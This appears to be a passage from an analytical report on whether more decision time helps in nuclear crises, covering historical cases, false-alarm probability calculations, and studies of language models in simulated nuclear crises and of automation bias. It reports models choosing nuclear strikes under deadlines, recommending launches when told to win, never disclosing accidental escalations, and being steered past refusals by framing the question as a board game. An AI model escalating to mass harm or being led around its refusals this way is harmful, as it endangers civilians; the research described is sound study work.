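His documents have a weakness as evidence. A minister who writes that he has no choice may believe it, or he may be bargaining with an ally or preparing an excuse. Time pressure also increased as war came closer, so it is hard to tell from the documents which caused the other. But the pattern is a reason to expect that a tight deadline harms the search for options as well as the checking of facts.

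### A fortnight, then four days

The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan had a slow phase and a fast one. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, after 15 days of preparation and diplomacy, India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery until 10 May, when senior officers agreed to a ceasefire by telephone.

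India prepared for a fortnight and still launched the strikes, and the time may have been useful mainly for planning them. In the fast phase, both governments had only hours to respond to each new attack, but neither used nuclear weapons. The crisis therefore offers little support for the claim that slow decisions lead to peace and quick ones to disaster.

Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, argues in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026) that drone surveillance sped up the alerts in at least one phase of the episode and left less room for verification and diplomacy. Her opinion article gives no source for this claim. She also credits past restraint partly to hesitation, which is plausible, but she does not show that either government made a worse decision in May 2025 because information arrived sooner.

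### Crises differ in more than their length

These cases cannot show how much difference time makes by itself. Kennedy had far more nuclear weapons than Khrushchev and overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba. The governments of 1914 had alliances to honour and armies that depended on mobilising early. Even if they had all had two weeks to decide, they might have decided differently from one another.

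Leaders' aims also affect how long a crisis lasts. A leader who wants to avoid war will look for ways to prolong the talks, while one who wants war may cut them short. A long crisis may therefore end peacefully more because of what the leaders wanted than because they had more time. Scholars call this a selection problem, because short and long crises differ in ways that themselves affect the outcome. War also ends a crisis, so crises that lead quickly to war are short by definition.

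The few known false alarms of nuclear attack cannot show how likely the next one is to end harmlessly. All of them ended without a nuclear launch, but an alarm that had started a nuclear war would probably have left nobody to write its history. The Soviet record is also incomplete, and Podvig notes that most of it comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Comparing decisions within one crisis avoids some of these difficulties. Between 16 and 20 October, Kennedy faced the same opponent with much the same forces, but his preferred option changed. He had also received new photographs and estimates, so the change did not come from reflection alone. The chiefs had the same four days and still wanted a large attack. Extra time seems to have helped Kennedy, who was looking for a way to avoid bombing Cuba, and to have had little effect on the chiefs, who were not.

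### What a second alarm is worth

The false alarms raise the narrower question of how much more a leader knows after a second check, which a calculation can help answer. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 1,000 before any alarm sounds. A detector catches 99 percent of real attacks, but also gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the occasions when there is no attack. Imagine 100,000 such occasions:

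- On 100 of them there is an attack, and the detector catches 99.
- On the other 99,900 there is no attack, but the detector gives 999 false alarms.

That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. The chance of an attack after one alarm is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by ten to one, even though the detector seems to be 99 percent accurate. Similarly, Hart and Goldwater report that American officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. Only four alerts in that period led to a higher-level conference, and one of the four concerned real missiles, which the Soviets had fired from the Kuril Islands for training. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive, that conference ended after five minutes, when both tracked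 missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

Now suppose a second detector, just as accurate, also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it will confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. The chance of an attack rises to

98 / (98 + 10) ≈ 91%

If the second detector stays silent instead, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, roughly where it was before any alarm. Officers were in this position in 1979 and 1980, when the satellites and radars contradicted NORAD's display.

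This calculation assumes that the two detectors make errors independently. If the second detector repeats the first one's errors, it will confirm all 999 false alarms along with the real attacks, and the chance of an attack stays at 9 percent. If it repeats only half of the false alarms, two alarms still imply a chance of only about 16 percent. A leader who hears two warnings may feel much more certain in every case, whether or not the second warning adds any information.

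Two AI advisers could easily fail in the same way. If both read the same mistaken report about the Chinese ship, their agreement would be weak evidence that the report was right, while a call to the people who held the original intelligence could establish whether it was. Advisers that run on different software could also make the same mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train missile-warning algorithms on simulated attacks, because they have no large set of real ones. If two companies used similar simulations, their systems might have similar weaknesses.

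The starting estimate matters too. If political tension has already raised the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a single alarm implies a 50 percent chance of attack instead of 9 percent. This is one way to understand a warning from Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, included in the Archive's account of the American alarms. He thought officers might have reacted more dangerously to the same faults during serious tension with Moscow. They would have had some reason to take the alarm more seriously, even though it was still false.

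### When to wait

A second check takes time, and if the attack is real, the delay does some amount of harm, D. Suppose that acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real attack each do 100 units of harm. The check gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, so its errors do 1 unit of harm on average.

After one alarm, with a 9 percent chance of attack, the expected costs are:

- acting at once: 0.91 × 100 = 91
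- doing nothing: 0.09 × 100 = 9
- checking first: 1 + 0.09D

Checking is better than doing nothing as long as D is below about 89, so the leader should check unless the delay would be nearly as bad as ignoring the attack. If she has no time to check, she should still not act on a 9 percent alarm, even though people often treat a lack of time as a reason to act. On these figures, the expected harm from acting is ten times the expected harm from doing nothing.

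The answer changes when she is already 90 percent sure, which is about how sure two independent alarms would make her. Acting at once then has an expected loss of 10, and checking again has an expected loss of 1 + 0.9D, so checking is better only if D is below 10.

| Chance that the attack is real | Acting at once | Doing nothing | Checking first | Checking is best while D is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
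| 1% | 99 | 1 | 1 + 0.01D | never best |
| 9% | 91 | 9 | 1 + 0.09D | about 89 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 + 0.5D | 98 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 1 + 0.9D | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 1 + 0.99D | never best |

A check helps a leader most when she is unsure. If she is already 99 percent sure either way, the check is as likely to mislead her as she is to be wrong without it.

The assumption that both mistakes cost 100 matters as much as the probabilities. Launching nuclear missiles on a false alarm would start the war the leader was trying to survive. Suppose this mistake costs 1,000, while ignoring a real attack still costs 100 because her submarines could retaliate later. At 90 percent, acting at once then costs 100, and errors in the check cost about 2. Checking is now better than acting at once while D is below about 98, instead of 10. Schelling argued that a leader with secure forces can wait, and on these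 figures she should wait even when she is nearly convinced that the attack is real.

Governments can lower D before a crisis. The Soviet military did so by planning for heavy losses. In one document that Podvig describes, planners expected to lose roughly 85 percent of their mobile missile launchers and still be able to destroy 80 American targets with the rest. With a plan like that, leaders could wait for proof.

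In slower crises, D depends on the length of the delay. If the president waits until morning to send the escort to Taiwan, D may be small, because eight hours change little in a blockade that lasts for weeks. D could be large for a three-day wait while troops dig in on an island. D also grew for Kennedy as the missiles in Cuba became operational, so the first day of argument probably added less to D than the fifth.

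### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes only three choices, but in the Cuban missile crisis the most valuable use of time was finding a better option. On 17 October a blockade appeared to require a declaration of war, and three days later it was a workable plan. Because the calculation treats the options as fixed, it leaves out the value of a lawyer or diplomat who improves them.

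It also leaves out partial steps. In June 1980 the bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the alarm. This made waiting less dangerous, since the bombers could have escaped quickly if the attack had been real. But such steps can alarm the other side. Soviet leaders complained to Carter after the false alarm of November 1979, which had sent American fighters into the air. If they had put their own forces on alert during the false alarm, American officers might have taken that as evidence of a real attack.

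The check is unlikely to stay 99 percent accurate. If Holsti was right, people working against a deadline search less widely and see fewer alternatives, so a rushed check may miss more than an unhurried one. Repeated false alarms can also make people slower to believe a real one. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising the false data in 1980, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack after a series of similar errors.

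The calculation's largest omission is the opponent. It treats an attack as either happening or not, but in most crises the other government is still deciding what to do. As George and Schelling argued, a pause can give that government time to understand a demand and comply. Delay would then help, and D could be negative. The opponent may also use the pause to strengthen its position, which would raise D. A leader can ask her staff to estimate both effects, but neither satellites nor an AI adviser can observe a choice the other government has not yet made.

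## Do AI advisers lean towards escalation, and do deadlines make it worse?

The calculation about checking an alarm assumed that the check is wrong one time in a hundred. An AI adviser that tended to recommend force would err mostly in that direction, and a president who used her extra hours to consult it again might get the same bad advice. Researchers look for this tendency by putting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into invented crises and recording what they choose. The results vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers set up each test.

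The best-known early tests date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe how Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. Every model escalated at the start, none de-escalated over the two weeks, and nobody could find a pattern in the sudden escalations. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the researchers changed the scenario.

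### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence on deadlines comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

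On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. They picked from 30 actions and saw only a description of each. Payne also gave every action a number, which the models did not see. Some of the steps were:

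| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes and threaten strategic ones |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
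| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The side whose action had the higher number gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of five points ended the game.

In Payne's games, any action at a nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that it was an accident, as Schelling had advised leaders to do, but none of them ever did.

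Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took, returning forces to their starting positions, made up about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate more easily than to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules probably contributed too, because a concession gave up ground in a contest that one side had to win, and nothing rewarded a settlement.

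According to many press reports, someone used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Payne gives that percentage twice, with different meanings. In his results section, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. In his later discussion of the taboo on nuclear weapons, it is the share in which an action reached 450 or more, which he labels tactical nuclear use. Both come to 20 games out of 21, so the press figure has a basis in the paper. However, the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game could apparently count as nuclear use when a side had only threatened to destroy cities.

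### What changed when the games had a deadline

In nine of the games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its median peak, meaning the highest action it reached in a typical game, rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every deadline game. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then ordered a tactical nuclear strike, which won it the game.

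| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

Claude's median peak was about 850 both with and without a deadline, and neither Claude nor Gemini acted much more forcefully on average under a deadline. The evidence that deadlines make AI models more aggressive therefore comes from only one of the three models. Claude and Gemini were already so aggressive without a deadline that they had less room to become more so.

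Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had read that the enemy was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated its choices, which were a last warning (950) in one case and several tactical strikes (725) in the other. This shows some restraint at the top of the scale, but firing several nuclear weapons when an accident could escalate the war was not cautious.

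GPT-5.2's calmer play was calm only by the standards of this game. In one match, Payne describes it as acting passively on a turn when it chose a full-scale conventional assault, which is 80 on his list of actions.

### How much of this was the deadline?

Payne's games with deadlines had different stories from his open-ended games. In the open-ended games, the models' allies were watching, or a rising power was challenging a declining one. The deadline games involved a race for minerals, an enemy about to strike first, a plot to overthrow the government, and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

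The instructions in two of these stories pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. They stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action" in the story about an enemy strike, and that "all options must be considered" in the one about the plot, where the alternative was national annihilation. A model that followed these instructions might have escalated without any deadline.

GPT-5.2 played half of its eight deadline games in those two stories. In the other four, over the minerals and the standoff, the instructions did not urge a nuclear attack, although one side in the standoff was told it had to rely on nuclear deterrence. GPT-5.2's peaks in these four games still ranged from 450 to 950, and it won all of them. Against Claude, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline, so a weaker opponent does not explain the reversal. The deadline probably mattered for this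 model, but nobody can tell from these games how much.

Payne mentions that in earlier rounds, before he enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in the story about an enemy strike. Those rounds may offer a better comparison, but he gives no figures for them, and the story is not on his list of open-ended games.

Payne measured the deadline in turns. The models went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first, so they had no less opportunity to think, but they would have no later chance to act. A president who will lose an island on Friday unless she acts is in a similar position. She may have thought about it for weeks, but waiting now means losing the island. A president with six minutes to answer a missile warning has too little time to think, and Payne's games are weak evidence about advice needed that quickly.

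The sample is also small. GPT-5.2's 17 percent is one appearance out of six, and two of those six come from a single game it played against itself. Payne did not replay each match many times to measure how much the result varied by chance, and he warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

### The same model as an adviser

Two other research teams tested GPT-5.2 in 2026 as an adviser, and got nearly opposite results.

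*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what actions eight models would recommend to real countries. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or conflict. In those 76, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country, asked each question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

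Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of the answers on escalation recommended a nuclear option, nearly always a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Jensen and his co-authors still worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this often could make such threats seem more normal.

The researchers also added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear answers rose by about 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no clear change. A threat to survival is a similar kind of pressure to a deadline, though not the same, and it had a modest effect here.

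The country receiving the advice made more difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policies, since several states openly threaten early nuclear use. An older test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), also found that models generally recommended intervening abroad less often when advising Russia and China than when advising the United States, Britain or India.

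In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models each advise a country with nuclear weapons in the tenth and last round of a contest with a country that had none. A launch would win at once, and nobody could retaliate. In the instructions, Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 90 of its English runs, including the 30 in which its country was far ahead and would have won anyway.

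Other models' recommendations depended more on the situation. When their side was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When their side was losing badly, both recommended one in at least 90 percent. With the same instructions in Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell from 40 percent to zero when its side was far ahead, and from 93 to 17 percent when the sides were level. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, but could not inspect the training data to check.

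Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model might therefore refuse to advise an official who asks directly, but recommend a launch when the same question is presented as a game.

| Test | Role of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Leader | The higher action gains territory, and more turns follow | Reached 450 or more in 1 of 6 appearances |
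| Payne, deadline | Leader | The same, but the side that is ahead at the deadline wins | Reached 450 or more in 8 of 8 |
| Touchent | Adviser | Last round, no retaliation, instructions to win | Recommended a launch in 90 of 90 English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | One question with five options and no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |

### Models and human players

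Scores like these are hard to judge without knowing what people would have done. Jensen and his co-authors had no human answers to compare them with, and Payne's games had no human players.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, did make the comparison. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2, the same briefings and options as groups of students at American universities. Three of the exercises were international: one on the Middle East, one on the Arctic, and one on the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group chose economic, security and political actions for one government, discussed the results, and then chose again. (The fourth exercise was about a wildfire.)

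In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to 16 to 33 percent. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices stayed in the middle of the range. GPT-5.2 changed less than most of the other models. Some of the escalation in such tests probably occurs because the exercise gives everyone a worsening situation to respond to.

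MBA students are a poor substitute for a National Security Council, but one finding about the models is relevant to anyone who reads AI advice. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even though the choices became more severe. A leader who read only the reasons might not notice the change.

### Does longer reasoning make models more careful?

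Many newer models can work through a problem in writing before they answer. If this made their advice more cautious, a government could get some of the benefit of deliberation in a few extra seconds.

*WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 military scenarios, tests the effect of step-by-step reasoning on models newer than Payne's, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning increased the average compliance score of five models by 3.8 percentage points, mainly because the models raised legal considerations before they decided. It barely changed the quality of their decisions. The result is mildly encouraging, but the test did not measure escalation.

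Experiments that did look at escalation have had mixed results. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's war game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and asked it to write down private thoughts before it acted. Its average escalation score fell by 28 percent when these thoughts had to be about balancing its goals against unwanted reactions, and by 57 percent when they had to be about ways to de-escalate. Making the model's output less random also lowered the score, by up to 48 percent. The countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days in every version.

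Touchent found the reverse with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When its side was already winning, telling the model to do all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. With English instructions to do the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models, including o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI built for longer reasoning. In that study, Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not make catastrophic choices less likely.

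What a model reasons about seems to matter more than how long it reasons. Touchent examined the 30 English runs in which Sonnet was far ahead. Sonnet used moral language, such as references to civilians, in 13 of them and recommended a launch in only one of those. It recommended a launch in 11 of the other 17. This fits Elbaum and Panter's result, and it recalls July 1914, when Austria-Hungary's leaders spent their extra weeks preparing for war. It does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint, because a model produces its reasons and its decision together.

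Recognising the risk of escalation may not stop an AI adviser from escalating. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn.

### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results matter for AI advisers only if a model that plays a leader behaves much like one that advises a leader.

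There is a fair case that a model that escalates in games would also recommend escalation as an adviser. A government would use the same underlying model, which might well rank first for a president the action it picks for itself in a game. Touchent's results also show that the role of adviser does not make a model cautious, since GPT-5.2 was about as aggressive as it could be in that role.

The results from Jensen and his co-authors weaken the inference. Their models were also advisers, and almost never recommended nuclear use. The two tests of advisers differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but the most plausible explanation is the goal the models were given. Touchent's instructions told the models to win, and defined winning so that a launch guaranteed it. Payne's scoring similarly rewarded whoever escalated further. A model that escalates under such rules may be doing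 so more because it plays the game well than because it leans towards war. If so, an AI adviser's advice would depend heavily on the goal its users write down, and "break the blockade by Friday" may produce very different options from "end the blockade without a war".

Repeated play could be another reason for the difference. In Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models made single choices about border disputes and diplomacy, and chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. In his 2026 games, they had to respond turn after turn to an opponent that was also a model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling, whereas two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. A president who asks for advice once is not in such a loop, but she might be if both governments consulted their systems every morning for three weeks.

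The forecasts may be the part of Payne's games closest to an adviser's work. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive opponents would be, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. Overestimates could feed the mutual alarm that Schelling described, while underestimates would leave a leader unprepared. Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 50 points of the opponent's actual move, and 51 to 66 percent were, depending on the model. That standard is generous at the lower end of the scale, where a forecast of diplomatic protests (3) would count as accurate even if the opponent sent troops across the border (50).

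*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports a test in which models analysed the early stages of this year's war in the Middle East using only what was known at each point. The models were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics among several governments. At first they expected the fighting to be contained quickly, and they described escalation and exhaustion only later. An adviser that made this mistake would have encouraged complacency rather than alarm.

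No study described here tests the same model on the same crisis as both leader and adviser, with and without a deadline. Until one does, the safest reading is that current models have no single, fixed lean towards escalation. They can recommend extreme force when their instructions make force the way to win, and at least one model seems much more likely to do so when there is a last chance to act.

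### Would a slower procedure have changed the advice?

If a president waits until morning to read a model's answer, any benefit from the delay depends on what her staff do in the meantime, because waiting does not improve the answer itself.

The cheapest thing they can do is ask again. In the tests by Jensen and his co-authors, all five runs of a question on escalation gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others, although only the order of the options had changed. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat on one run in five. Staff who ask once have an 80 percent chance of seeing a calmer answer and learning nothing about the problem. If they ask five times, the chance that the threat appears at least once is

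1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

and with ten runs it is about 89 percent. This takes a few minutes, so even a government with only hours to respond could do it.

Asking a model the same question again does not help when it gives the same answer every time. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 runs when its side was already winning, and another hundred runs would probably have added nothing. To learn more, staff would have had to change the question, for instance by removing the instruction to win or by asking what would happen to the people in the other country. This would have taken more time, and someone would have had to suspect that the first question was the problem.

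Delay could even make the advice worse if the deadline is real. In one of Payne's games with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 ordered a conventional assault on turn 18 and several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. A government that deliberated for 18 turns before consulting it would have received its most dangerous recommendation with almost no time left to question it. Governments that deliberate slowly should therefore consult the AI adviser early and keep the early answers to compare with later ones.

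The president's deadline for the naval escort, eight on Tuesday morning, is different because she set it herself. Her staff should tell the AI adviser what will happen at eight if she does nothing and whether she could still send the ships on Wednesday, rather than describe that hour as the last chance to act. They could also ask the question with and without the deadline, and treat a large difference between the answers as a warning.

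The staff should also pass on their doubts about the intelligence. Claude began one game by returning its forces to their starting positions after reading that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent. It explained that the intelligence was only moderately reliable, with significant gaps, and that acting on it could set off the war Claude was trying to prevent. It could reason this way because the briefing included the caveat about reliability. If an analyst's summary had left that out, Claude would have had less reason to hold back.

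These tests can't show whether an AI adviser would recommend waiting if that were an option. Payne's list of 30 actions has no option to hold position while someone checks the facts. Jensen and his co-authors acknowledge that their options don't include asking for more information, and Touchent's models had to decide in the final round. The president's staff can offer the option to wait by asking the adviser to compare sending the escort tonight with using the night to check the facts, and to name the report that most needs checking.

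## Do people use extra time to check the machine's advice?

An AI adviser can identify the report that most needs checking, but somebody still has to check it. If the president puts off her decision on the escort from Monday afternoon until Tuesday morning, her staff gain about sixteen hours. They may use that time to test the recommendation, or to draft orders and press statements for a decision that everyone already regards as made.

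### How automation bias works

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, like the service members who prepared to board the Chinese ship. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alert, as may have happened when Maven did not flag the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

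Relying on a good system is often sensible. An analyst who rechecks every item from a program that is right 99 times in 100 will waste most of the day. But people who stop checking get out of practice and may no longer recognize a mistake. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

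Time pressure makes people more likely to accept advice unchecked, because accepting it takes seconds and checking it takes longer. Inexperience has the same effect, since someone who could not do the task unaided has no answer of their own to compare with the machine's. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only give advice. They blame this gap on a mistaken belief that such systems leave human judgement intact.

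Groups can make a check look more thorough than it is. Suppose three officials review a recommendation, and each would notice a certain error half the time. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

If the second and third officials assume that the first has checked, the chance stays at 50 percent, although the document carries three signatures.

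People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own judgement. A procedure that only taught officials to distrust machines would make such mistakes more likely.

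### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile by comparing three features, such as the shape of the tail, with a guide. They practised five times without a time limit and then judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could then change the answer.

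People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and practical experience. They estimated that after advice from the algorithm, people with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Their interpretation is that beginners are overconfident because they know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know where it fails.

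The differences are small, and the upper end of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they changed their answers on the algorithm's advice, no better than chance. Those with the most background were right nearly 70 percent of the time. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

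Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the algorithm in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time, but also hid features and always came last, so time pressure may explain little of the increase.

### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn and her co-authors repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9 percent. Counting only rounds when the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often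 when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while civilians hardly took this into account.

This is encouraging evidence that training helps, but not proof. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets volunteered, and they were students rather than serving officers.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, a figure that probably overstates their distrust. The 702 participants each had five easy rounds and got AI advice in four rounds out of nine, which works out to about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 1,592, close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

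*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real military work. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a recreated interface of a targeting system in actual use. The abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the AI rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, the aversion shrank and people evaluated the advice more thoughtfully.

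Soldiers who know researchers are watching may take more care than they would in war. The result also seems to conflict with the account of the Lavender user who spent 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and her co-authors think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that soldiers used Lavender according to the level of confidence their commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the rules relied too heavily on Lavender, and a more sceptical operator would have changed little. A president faces the same danger if her staff's instructions exempt forecasts above some percentage from further review.

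Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed a more senior group, officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI in strategic deliberations. They generally trusted it, but their trust depended on non-lethal use, high precision and human oversight. Officers may act differently in a real crisis than their survey answers suggest.

Few experiments vary the time available while holding the task constant. In a Belgian study, *the impact of time constraints on moral decision making*, military participants acting as drone operators had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI help. Even 15 seconds was only long enough to look at the screen again. None of these experiments compares people who had a minute with those who had an afternoon, so they cannot show whether a president's staff would use sixteen hours well.

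### What chess players did after the machine helped

A chess experiment offers better evidence on what happens after someone accepts a machine's advice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official master titles, to play full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but suggested no move. In the rest, players had no help.

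Players who were told the best move did best on that move. On later moves, when they were on their own again, they made more mistakes, took longer and struggled to readjust. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. They attribute it to players putting in less effort when the machine supplied the answer, which left them less prepared for the position that followed.

Alerts that didn't reveal a move made players slow down and think. They improved the immediate decision less than revealing the move did, but players also did better on the moves that followed. For expert players, the alerts gave more than 70 percent of the benefit of being told the move. Weaker players gained less from them.

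The president could find herself in a similar position. If she sends the escort because the AI adviser ranked it first, and a Chinese ship then blocks the convoy, she may have an hour to decide what to do next. She will be less ready if her advisers never worked out why the escort was better than an airlift, or how they expected Beijing to respond. An alert that the decision would be hard to reverse and rested on a single report might have led them to discuss both questions.

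This result may not carry over to a crisis. A chess program is far stronger than any human player and can calculate which positions are critical, but nobody has a reliable way to identify the turning points of a blockade. Officials would soon learn to ignore an AI adviser that flagged ten decisions a day. If it flagged none, they might conclude that nothing important was happening. Chess players also see the whole board, and one side's gain is the other's loss, while two governments in a crisis may both want a way out.

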